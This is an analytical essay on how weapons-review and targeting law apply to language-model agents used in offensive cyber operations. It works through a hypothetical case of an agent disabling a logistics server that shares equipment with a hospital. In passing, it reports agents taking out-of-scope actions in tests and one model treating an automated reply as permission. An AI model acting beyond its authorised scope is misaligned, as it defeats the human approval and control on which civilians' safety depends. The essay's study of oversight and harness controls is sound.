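Article 36 covers "new" weapons, and lawyers generally accept that modifying a weapon enough makes it new. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) is a non-binding but very influential study by international experts of how existing law applies to cyber operations. According to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), the manual calls for a new review after "significant changes" but not after "minor changes" that leave the operational effects the same. The table shows one plausible way to apply this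 to an agent.

| Change | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| New address for the logistics server | No change to the weapon, so targeting law covers it |
| Different format for the logs | Minor |
| New tool that can erase disks | Significant |
| New model version | Significant, unless tests show the same effects |
| Provider updates its safety classifier | Uncertain, and the force may not know about it |

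Ordinary variation between runs does not trigger a new review, because the configuration stays the same. A review of the agent's full range of behaviour would cover each run within that range. This reasoning does not apply to an agent that stores lessons from one run and uses them in the next, because its configuration gradually changes.

Reviewers can often tell whether a change to fixed-logic malware is minor by reading the altered code. They can't do this with an agent, because a small change in wording or software may change its effects. They have to test the new configuration to find out whether it needs a review, and that testing may be most of the work of a review.

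States and scholars also disagree about how often to review a weapon. Australia's guide extends the review of autonomous weapons across their whole service life, while Buchan thinks Article 36 requires a new review only after a material change. In his examples, software that defends a state's own network needs a new review if developers modify it to pursue attackers into the attackers' networks, but making a drone lighter doesn't require one. Most changes to an agent fall between these two clear cases.

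Germany reviews cyber means while planning an operation and combines the review with the search for precautions. Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano, writing for the Lieber Institute, suggest this approach as a model for AI. It suits agents in one respect, because planners may not settle an agent's final configuration until they know the target. But a few hundred rehearsals can take months on a single replica, so a review that starts with the planning could have little evidence to assess.

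Most of the Tallinn experts thought that advice from a commander's legal adviser could replace a formal review of a cyber weapon. Buchan doubts this would work for complex AI, because commanders and their advisers may lack both the technical knowledge and access to people who have it. A sensible combination would be to review a family of configurations thoroughly at an early stage, then check the exact configuration more briefly during planning.

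### Advice for the commander

Buchan's main proposal is that a review should tell commanders how to use a weapon lawfully, as well as approving or rejecting it. He calls this a "dyadic process". In his example, tests show that an armed autonomous vehicle distinguishes soldiers from civilians well when it drives slowly on stable ground in good weather, and much less well otherwise. The reviewer would give commanders a checklist of these conditions.

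For the logistics-server agent, a checklist might allow only the tested model version, require an address filter, and forbid using the agent while the hospital's backup is running. If the developers can't explain or predict an AI system well enough, Buchan would have reviewers consider stricter conditions, such as defensive use only, stable environments or direct human control throughout. If those conditions are impossible or inadequate, reviewers may have to reject the system.

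The proposal is useful because Article 36 already requires states to consider "some" circumstances as well as all of them. But the proposal depends on commanders being able to check the conditions at the time. They can see how fast a vehicle is moving and what the weather is, but both they and the reviewer may not know which feature of a tasking or network makes an agent leave its scope.

### The rules for a particular attack

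Targeting law applies to the operation itself. The main rules in Additional Protocol I are as follows.

| Rule | Article | In the logistics-server case |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | 48, 52 | Attack only military objectives, which may include the server but not the hospital |
| No indiscriminate attacks | 51(4) | Direct the attack at a specific military objective and be able to limit its effects |
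| Proportionality | 51(5)(b), 57(2)(a)(iii) | Do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the advantage |
| Verification | 57(2)(a)(i) | Do everything feasible to check that the target is a military objective |
| Choice of means and methods | 57(2)(a)(ii) | Take feasible precautions to avoid or minimise harm to the hospital |
| Suspension | 57(2)(b) | Stop if it becomes apparent that the attack would break the rules |

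Two attacks that look alike can differ in law because the attackers had different information. In Buchan's example, a soldier hears leaves rustle and fires blindly into a wood. Her attack is probably indiscriminate, but it probably would not be if intelligence had warned her of an attack from that wood. Similarly, a login is harder to defend legally when the agent only guesses that an unknown machine belongs to the target than when it has a confirmed address.

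The risk to the hospital can also be indirect. The CCDCOE, NATO's cyber defence research centre, explains in its guide to cyber law that planners who reasonably expect an attack on a power grid to cause deaths in an emergency ward must include those deaths in the proportionality assessment. Most military manuals do not limit the assessment to immediate harm, though one does. Expected harm from overloading equipment that the hospital shares with the logistics server would therefore count, even if the agent never touched a hospital machine.

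The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) stresses that incidental civilian harm is lawful only if the attacker both complied with the proportionality rule and took all feasible precautions. Precautions may matter more in practice than proportionality when the risk is 2%.

In the earlier example, the 2% figure is an average of a 20% risk on nights when the hospital's backup is running and no risk on other nights. If the planners can find out when the backup runs and choose another night, they remove this risk. If they could easily have found out but did not, they might attack on a night when the risk is ten times what they told the commander.

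Whether to launch three agents together or in turn is also a choice of method. By the earlier calculation, both are equally likely to succeed, but launching in turn and stopping at the first success roughly halves the risk to the hospital. If there is time to launch them in turn, the duty to minimise harm favours doing so. Article 57(3) also requires the force to target another server instead if interrupting it would bring a similar military advantage with less danger to civilians.

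A proposed digital emblem may eventually help an agent to recognise a hospital. The Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026) describes an ICRC-led project to mark the digital systems of medical units, much as a red cross marks an ambulance. A NATO centre's exercise tested the technology in 2025. A harness could check for the emblem before every action, if the check did not reveal the operation. This would help to stop an agent from logging in to a marked hospital machine, but probably not from overloading the hosting provider's unmarked equipment.

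### The duty to stop

Article 57(2)(b) requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, notes that some weapons, such as missiles and shells, can't be recalled after launch. But he argues that every autonomous system must be able to cancel an attack, whether the warning comes from outside or from information the system has gathered.

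An agent's run can last hours, and its harness can stop it between any two actions, so a force would find it hard to argue that suspension was impossible. But an officer or a program has to notice the problem first. If an early finding about shared storage drops out of the agent's context window, it will still be in the log, but it will help only if one of them is looking for it there.

*Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* reports a panel's conclusion that commanders must watch for signs that an AI system is behaving in unintended ways, and judge during the operation whether its use is still lawful. For an agent, this suggests that planners should agree beforehand which discoveries will pause the run. They would also need to rehearse the pause, since stopping midway has its own risks.

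### Does a 2% risk count as "expected" harm?

Articles 51 and 57 prohibit an attack that "may be expected" to cause excessive civilian harm. There are two main ways to apply these words to an uncertain outcome. The Tallinn Manual's experts considered both and disagreed.

Most of the Tallinn experts treated expectation as a threshold. A harm counts in full if the attacker reasonably expects it, and not at all if the attacker regards it as merely speculative. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, describe a wider tendency to understand certainty as a point beyond which the attacker is "certain enough". A minority of the experts thought that the probability of a harm should also affect its weight, so that less military advantage would be needed to justify a less likely harm.

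The minority's approach can be written as a probability-weighted average:

H = Σ p_i × h_i

Here h_i is the harm in one possible outcome and p_i is its probability. Suppose nine in ten disturbances only slow the hospital's records, while one in ten stops vital equipment and kills five patients. The slowdown might not count as harm, because the Tallinn experts excluded mere inconvenience. The probability of the fatal outcome is a tenth of the 2% chance of a disturbance, or 0.2%.

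| Reading | Deaths to weigh against the advantage |
|---|---|
| Probability-weighted average | 0.01 |
| Threshold, if 0.2% is high enough | 5 |
| Threshold, if 0.2% is too low | 0 |

The threshold can therefore be much stricter or much looser than the average, depending on where a lawyer sets it, and the treaty gives no figure. In everyday language, nobody "expects" an outcome that occurs once in 500 attempts, but a force that has measured this rate can hardly call the outcome speculative.

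Averaging avoids the sudden jump from nothing to five deaths, and it also gives sensible totals over a campaign. If 50 separate operations each carry a 2% risk of disturbing the hospital, the expected number of disturbances is one, and the chance of at least one is 64%. EJIL: Talk!'s *Chatham House Report on Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* explains that the rule compares the harm expected from a specific attack with the advantage anticipated from it. So under a threshold that ignores 2% risks, a lawyer could approve all 50 operations without counting a harm that will probably occur.

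Averaging can make a rare disaster look trivial. A 1% chance of one death and a one-in-a-million chance of 10,000 deaths both average to a hundredth of a death, a figure a commander may not know how to use. If planners discount harm by its probability, they also have to discount the advantage, so an agent with a 60% chance of stopping the server offers only 60% of the value of stopping it.

*Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (Gillard, 2018) separates the assessment into foreseeability, weight and excessiveness. This order allows a compromise in which lawyers include every reasonably foreseeable outcome but give less weight to less likely ones. For the hospital, they would record a 0.2% chance of five deaths as well as the average of 0.01 deaths, so the commander could see both how bad the outcome would be and how unlikely it is. This goes further than most of the Tallinn experts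 would, but it makes the best use of the results of repeated runs.

### The reasonable commander

The law judges a commander on the information available at the time, not on the result. In 2003, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, for attacks on civilians in Sarajevo. The tribunal tested proportionality by asking whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

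The outcome of one run doesn't by itself show whether the attack was lawful. The logistics-server agent disturbs the hospital in one run in fifty even when the estimate is right, and a commander who knew of a serious risk and ignored it can still get a clean run.

The test also limits what a force can gain by avoiding rehearsal. Without rehearsal, the force may have no figure for the risk to the hospital, but a reasonable commander would know that agents vary and would ask for one if there was time. The commander would also know of public evidence, such as AISI's finding that agents took out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs, although AISI tested a different configuration.

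How much checking is reasonable depends on the circumstances. According to the workshop report that the Lieber Institute published on AI in cyber operations, fewer precautions are feasible in a fast operation, so a commander may sometimes reasonably rely on an AI system's output without verifying it. The report also describes a concern that people may skip verification out of habit even when they have time. A planned interruption at 02:00 usually leaves days or weeks for checking, so lack of time would be a poor reason to skip it.

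Jensen cites the Japanese legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki's view that the proportionality rule is not tied to the judgement of human commanders and that a machine could one day apply it. This is mostly theoretical for current agents, and the people who choose the target and approve the tasking remain responsible for what they could foresee.

### Is an agent unlawful if nobody can foretell its path?

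A critic might argue that nobody can apply these rules to an agent without knowing in advance what it will do. The ICRC maintains that those who plan and carry out attacks must make context-specific judgements. A reviewer may also have little reason to trust a good test record without an explanation for it. Buchan cautions that such a record "may be more luck than judgement".

Jensen replies that the law requires attacks to comply with certain rules and does not require a human to make each decision. He quotes Paul Ney, then the US Defense Department's general counsel, who said in 2019 that human control can help to implement these rules but should not be "an end in itself". In an example Jensen borrows from the researcher Merel Ekelhof, a pilot flying above cloud bombs an unseen target, relying on earlier checks by a targeting team and on the weapon's guidance system. The pilot does not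 know exactly how the bomb will steer itself, but this does not make the attack unlawful.

Courts also consider where a weapon's effects fall when deciding whether it is indiscriminate. In May 1995, Croatian Serb forces fired Orkan rockets carrying cluster bombs at Zagreb and killed seven people. When fired from their maximum range, the rockets could miss by about a kilometre in any direction. The Yugoslavia tribunal found in 2007 that they could not hit specific targets at that range, and convicted the Croatian Serb leader Milan Martić. The problem was how widely the rockets spread in a densely populated city, rather than that no one could predict each rocket's flight.

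In 2021, the ICRC proposed banning unpredictable autonomous weapons, which it defined as those whose effects their users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. An agent that reached one server by a hundred different routes, with the same limited effect each time, would not obviously fall under that definition.

This reply is convincing when the target stays fixed, as in Erdem's experiment, where GPT-4o-mini's successful runs all took different paths but attacked the same machine. It is much less convincing when a different path leads to a different target. Ekelhof's pilot can rely on the team's checks because the team checked that particular target. If an agent selects a second machine to disable during a run, nobody has verified that machine under Article 57(2)(a)(i) unless someone approved it beforehand or checks it before the agent acts.

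The reply also depends on the force knowing the likely effects. But the force may have estimated the harmful effects using a replica that lacks the hospital's backup. The agent's unpredictable path is then not a legal problem in itself, but it makes the effects harder to establish. A force can reduce this problem by limiting the agent to verified machines and to tools with well-understood effects, so that mostly the agent's path remains unpredictable.

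### Which cyber operations count as attacks?

Most of the targeting rules apply only to "attacks", which Article 49(1) defines as acts of violence against the adversary. States and scholars disagree about whether an operation that stops a computer without breaking it counts as an attack. In *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age*, Rain Liivoja of the University of Queensland arranges the positions from narrowest to broadest. The table applies them to three possible outcomes of the logistics-server operation, assuming that nobody is hurt.

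| What makes an operation an attack | Stops for two hours, then recovers | Needs a new part | Keeps running but loses supply records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, if it is purely digital | No | No | No |
| Expected injury, death or physical damage | No | Disputed | No |
| Loss of function that requires replacing parts | No | Yes | No |
| Any disabling of the system's function | Yes | Yes | No |
| Corruption or destruction of data | Yes | Yes | Yes |

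Nobody publicly defends the narrowest definition of a cyber attack. Rule 92 of *Tallinn Manual 2.0* defines one as an operation expected to cause injury, death or physical damage. Most of the manual's experts counted a system as damaged if it needed new parts, and Ukraine recently took a similar view. A minority of the experts also counted disabling a system, and several states have more recently accepted that data can be an object of attack. The US manual compares a cyber operation with a physical one that has the same effects. Emily Bobenrieth, a US Army lawyer, suggests in *US military legal doctrine and the emerging wartime cyber environment* that the US approach could be refined.

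An agent given the same tasking could produce any of the three outcomes, depending on the run, so on some readings the operation would be an attack in one run and not in another. A fixed program would mostly avoid this difficulty. The lawyer has to classify the operation before anyone knows which outcome will occur. Since the usual test refers to effects that the force reasonably expects, the lawyer must again decide how probable an effect has to be. If the planners expected patients to die, the operation would be an attack even under the Tallinn experts' narrow test.

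In their Lieber Institute article, Pouw and Pijpers describe two allies that use the same AI-driven malware against a common enemy. The malware disables military systems but also seriously harms civilian ones. One ally classifies the operation as an attack, so it must apply the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. The other classifies it as an ordinary military operation and considers itself free of those rules. Pouw and Pijpers warn that this could encourage states to design operations that stay just below the threshold for an attack.

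The dispute also affects the weapons review. Jevglevskaja (2021), in *Challenges to Article 36 Reviews Posed by (Autonomous) Cyber Capabilities*, points out that a cyber capability may do more harm than a conventional weapon and still escape review because its effects do not amount to an attack. A force that is unsure whether the effects amount to an attack could apply the attack rules anyway. This would somewhat limit its freedom of action, but its approval would not depend on which outcome the agent produced.

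Some protection applies even to cyber operations that don't amount to an attack. Article 57(1) requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations. Jensen reports that the Tallinn experts took this to mean staying aware of the situation throughout a cyber operation. Hospitals also have special protection, which many lawyers read as a ban on disrupting medical work even without an attack. Bobenrieth points to the older rules on destroying or seizing enemy property, which lawyers often overlook in this context.

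### Which rules apply outside armed conflict?

Pouw and Pijpers think the vast majority of offensive cyber operations take place outside armed conflict, where humanitarian law does not apply. Vestner and Borgesano note that weapons reviews generally leave out cyber tools intended only for such operations. If a state later wants to use one of these tools in an armed conflict, it should review it then, even if its intelligence service has used it for years.

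In peacetime, the main legal limits include the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, the rule against coercive intervention in another state's affairs, human rights law and respect for sovereignty. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* treats a violation of sovereignty as a breach of international law, but the United Kingdom does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule. If an agent mistyped an address and disrupted a hospital in a third country, that country could complain of a violation under the manual's view, even though nobody meant to affect the hospital.

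A peacetime planner can't rely on the rule that permits incidental civilian harm if it is not excessive, because that rule belongs to humanitarian law. Human rights law allows lethal force only in much narrower circumstances, although states disagree about how far their duties under it extend to people abroad. Self-defence has its own proportionality requirement, but the Lieber Institute's *Parsing Proportionality* stresses that it concerns the nature and extent of the forcible response, not collateral damage. A 2% risk of harming a hospital that might be acceptable for a major advantage in war could therefore be very hard to justify in peacetime.

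## What evidence should be enough to approve an operation?

No treaty specifies how sure a commander must be before approving an operation, and neither the US nor the UK government appears to have published a required level of confidence. The United States has detailed public rules for approving autonomous weapons, but they exclude cyber capabilities, and the rules for approving individual cyber operations are largely secret. An approver could ask for good test results, a fixed plan, control over each important step, or assurance that even the worst outcome would be tolerable.

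### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. Among other things, they check that the weapon can finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, and that it will stop or request an operator's input if it cannot. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for urgent military need.

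The directive's scope clause excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", so US forces could use an agent against the logistics server without these approvals. The previous version also exempted cyber weapons, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported that the department kept the exclusion when it revised the directive.

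Even if the directive covered agents, it would not specify how much evidence is enough. It requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as anticipated and that failures will be rare and limited. It defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It requires one official to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but gives no numbers. The Arms Control Association points out that the directive also does not define its main requirement, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

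Some of the testing rules suit fixed-logic systems better than agents. After a software change, for example, testers must identify any new "operating states" and describe how the weapon behaves in each. An agent's state includes all the text in its context, so testers could not list every state. Other rules would transfer more easily, such as the requirement for a new senior review if a weapon's algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved.

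### New rules in 2026

In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, 90 days to issue the update and required annual reviews. It is unclear whether the department met the early September deadline, so the cyber exclusion may have changed. The definitions are also disputed. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating them instead of replacing them.

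The memorandum's requirements apply to all AI that national security agencies adopt, which would include cyber agents. Systems must be reliable, meaning they perform as required under given conditions, and robust, meaning they maintain performance under varied conditions, including unintended ones. Repeated rehearsals in one setup would test an agent's reliability, and rehearsals in many setups would test its robustness. The memorandum also required officials to submit standard testing methods within 120 days, though they may classify some of the methods.

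Agencies must also use contracts or other means to prevent any company from materially modifying an AI system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If providers complied, a force renting a model would know about a change to its safety classifier in advance, instead of finding out when its agent started behaving differently.

Programs do not always follow such guidance. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials responsible for ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the officials had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their projects after deployment. Pentagon guidance from 2021 encourages such monitoring but is not binding. Most of the projects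 had taken at least initial steps to follow the guidance, and some were at an early stage. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, so these ten may not be typical.

### What remains secret

The main US policy on approving offensive cyber operations is a classified presidential memorandum from 2018, known as NSPM-13. Paul Ney, then the Defense Department's general counsel, said in 2020 that it allows the president to delegate well-defined authorities to the defense secretary for time-sensitive operations. The conditions on those authorities and the evidence that approvers require are not public.

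Federal law requires the defense secretary to notify congressional committees within 48 hours after certain sensitive cyber operations. An operation outside acknowledged hostilities can require notice if planners expected "medium or high" collateral effects, but the law doesn't define those levels numerically.

US targeting doctrine has also become less public. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, covers an April 2026 revision that is unclassified but has not been released. The revision describes an expected shift from humans initiating actions to AI initiating them while humans monitor. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions but doesn't provide them.

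The UK's National Cyber Force, which carries out offensive cyber operations, published principles in 2023 saying that its operations should be accountable, precise and calibrated. This means acting lawfully under proper oversight, timing and targeting operations precisely, and carefully assessing their impact. The principles don't specify how many tests an operation needs or how much risk is acceptable. An agent that varied its path between runs could satisfy them if its targets and effects stayed within the approved limits, but outsiders can't tell whether British approvers would accept such an agent.

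### Four ways to decide

Few officials have publicly taken a position on language-model agents in cyber operations, so the closest parallels come from other weapons and from software.

| What the approver accepts | Speed | Burden on the approver | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A measured spread of outcomes, with stated limits on harm | Slow to test, fast in the operation | Judging statistics beforehand | Harms too rare to appear in tests |
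| A fixed plan only | Fast to run, slow to revise | Reading every step and branch | The plan's effects on a target that may have changed |
| Each consequential step as the agent proposes it | A pause at every approval | Close attention throughout the run | Harmful steps that the approver misses |
| Only operations whose worst outcome is tolerable | Fast once the limits are in place | Establishing the worst outcome | Tolerable, if the force has judged it correctly |

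The best argument for approving a measured spread of outcomes is that commanders already do this when they approve bombing. Such an approval also lets an agent adapt to a changed network without waiting for permission. A counter-drone memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in September 2026 follows similar reasoning. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, approvers should grant interim or conditional approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay. Some details may have changed, because the department later issued a corrected copy (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). But delay matters less in a planned operation against a server than when a drone is approaching.

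Approving an operation with a range of possible outcomes requires someone who can judge the tests. Buchan argues that legal reviewers don't have to be technology experts but must understand how a system was trained and what its test results mean. Testing also gives little protection against very rare disasters. A force that would accept no more than a 1-in-100,000 chance of some grave harm would need about 300,000 runs without that harm to show that its agent met the limit.

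A fixed plan lets the approver read each action before accepting responsibility for it. US Army regulations make commanders responsible for everything their command "does or fails to do", according to the Lieber Institute's article on gaps in the law of armed conflict. The Pentagon's guidance on AI-generated code is a model for reviewing plans that an agent has written. Developers must treat the code as unverified, and a person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

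However, a fixed plan can go out of date during the review. If the target changes in some important way on one day in ten, 27% of plans would be out of date after a three-day review. The force would then have to revise them and restart the review, or launch operations that are likely to fail.

If a person approves each consequential step, the agent can still adapt, but the person decides on the most important actions. The Pentagon's public position is close to this. An official said in a statement quoted by NDTV that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", although Directive 3000.09 does not use that phrase.

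An officer can manage the approvals only if few steps count as consequential. Suppose the logistics-server agent takes 200 actions and the officer needs two minutes to assess each one. Assessing all of them would take 6 hours and 40 minutes, but assessing ten would take 20 minutes. Even with only ten steps to assess, an officer who wrongly rejected 5% of sound steps would reject at least one in 40% of runs.

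The officer may also miss the harmful step. If each disturbance of the hospital comes from one step that the officer reviews, and the officer catches 90% of these steps, the risk falls from 2% to 0.2%. But if half of the disturbances come from actions that skip review because nobody classed them as consequential, such as copying a large file over shared equipment, the risk falls only to 1.1%. Even in the first case, only one in 500 reviewed steps would be harmful, so the officer could easily get into the habit of approving everything. The harness would also have to enforce the approvals, since GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated an automated reply as permission.

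If agents are confined to operations whose worst outcome is tolerable, there is no need to estimate how often something goes wrong. This also protects against behaviour that never appeared in rehearsal. Buchan's suggestion of stricter conditions for systems that developers can't explain and the ICRC's proposal to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons lend some support to this approach. The Department of Defense uses partly similar reasoning in its directive, which exempts from senior review some systems that defend bases or apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

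By this standard, the force could not use the agent against the logistics server while the hospital depends on the same equipment. It could use the agent on a separate military network if technical limits kept it there. But forces can misjudge the worst outcome, as AISI's range tests showed when agents took actions against real people and organisations. The standard can also lead to more harm if the alternative is worse. Bombing the hosting provider's building instead would almost certainly cut off the hospital and might kill people.

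A force can combine these approaches within one operation. As in the earlier example of a delayed effect, the agent could prepare the interruption and leave an officer to trigger it, so the officer would make one decision during the run instead of ten. Someone who approves an operation only if its worst outcome is tolerable would still object, because the agent could overload the shared equipment before the officer had anything to approve.

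### What an approval file would contain

The following list combines ideas from the published rules, the legal commentary and the experiments on agents. It does not come from any government's procedure. The figures are invented but match the earlier rates for the logistics-server agent.

| Entry | What it would record |
|---|---|
| Configuration tested | Model version, settings, harness, tools, address filter and the full text of the tasking |
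| Number and independence of runs | 300 runs, ten in each of 30 setups of the replica, with anything that runs shared |
| Outcomes with 95% intervals, if runs are independent | Server stopped in 180 runs (54% to 66%), ready by 02:00 in 159 (47% to 59%), hospital disturbed in 6 (0.7% to 4.3%) |
| Differences between test and target | No live defenders, simulated hospital traffic, a backup schedule that is a month old |
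| Worst outcomes seen | The longest disturbance of the hospital, how the agent caused it, and what the filter blocked |
| Conditions that void the approval | Any change to the configuration, a change of hosting equipment, or a hospital backup that night |

The configuration entry has a precedent in the Pentagon's software guidance. MeriTalk reports that teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. For an agent, the record would also have to include the tasking and the harness.

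Suppose all six disturbances occurred in the three setups in which the hospital's backup was running. Results from runs in the same setup would then have a correlation of about 0.18. By the earlier formula, the 300 runs would give about as much information about the risk to the hospital as 113 independent runs, and the upper end of the interval would rise from 4.3% to more than 6%. The file therefore needs to include results for each setup as well as the total.

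The entry on differences between test and target will probably be the hardest to complete. In their Lieber Institute article on reviews of war algorithms, Vestner and Borgesano caution that reproducing reality in simulations remains particularly complex for both cyber tools and AI. They also describe proposals for standard frameworks to examine software's design and performance. A standard format would make it harder to omit awkward differences, but reviewers could still miss differences that nobody had noticed.

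The conditions that void an approval need to be ones someone can check shortly before launch. For example, an officer can check whether the server's address still belongs to the same machine, but "the network has changed" is too vague to check. A separate list should give the events that will stop a run already in progress, such as discovering an unexpected connection to the hospital.

### Why an average success rate misleads

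An average success rate depends on the mix of test conditions as well as on the agent. In the earlier example, the agent succeeded 90% of the time when its account was active and 30% when the account was locked. If 80 of 100 rehearsals used an active account, the expected average would be 78%. If only 20 did, it would be 42% for the same agent. Neither average would give an approver the chance of success on a particular night, which is 90% if the account is active and 30% if it is locked.

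The 2% average risk to the hospital has the same problem, because all six disturbances in the approval file came from the 30 runs made during a backup. The other 270 runs had none, so the 95% upper bound on the risk is about 1.1% for nights without a backup. An approver who saw only the average might refuse the operation on a night without a backup, or approve it on a night with one.

A success rate also leaves out what happens in the other runs. One agent might succeed 60% of the time and otherwise fail harmlessly, while another succeeds 70% of the time but disturbs the hospital in 5% of runs. Many commanders would prefer the first agent despite its lower success rate.

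### Why statistics can't set the threshold

Statistics can estimate how often an agent will succeed or cause harm, but not how much harm a success is worth. A simple model shows how much depends on this judgement. Let p be the chance of success, V the value of success, and H the harm of disturbing the hospital on the same scale. If nothing else matters, the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm only when the chance of a disturbance, q, satisfies

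q < p × V / H

With a 60% chance of success, the highest acceptable risk depends on how the approver compares the harm with the benefit.

| How bad a disturbance is, compared with the value of success | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 6% |
| 30 times | 2% |
| 100 times | 0.6% |

If the 300 runs were independent, the interval for the risk to the hospital would be 0.7% to 4.3%. An approver who considers a disturbance ten times as bad as success is good would accept any risk in that range, while one who considers it 100 times as bad would accept none. More testing probably wouldn't change either decision, but it could help the approver whose limit is 2%, because the true risk might be above or below that limit.

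The model leaves out several requirements. The law requires the force to take feasible precautions even when the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm. The approver also has to compare the agent with the alternatives, including waiting. The panel convened by the Lieber Institute concluded that commanders must weigh the risks of not using an AI system as well as those of using it.

Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, seems to set a much stricter standard. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people must have confidence that AI will "deliver violence only where we intend it". No finite number of clean runs could meet this standard if it means no risk at all. If it allows a small risk, someone still has to set the limit.

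The confidence level is also a choice. After 30 clean runs, the upper bound on the risk is 5.2% at 80% confidence, 9.5% at 95% and 14.2% at 99%. Researchers often use 95% by convention, but there is no mathematical reason to prefer that level for a hospital.
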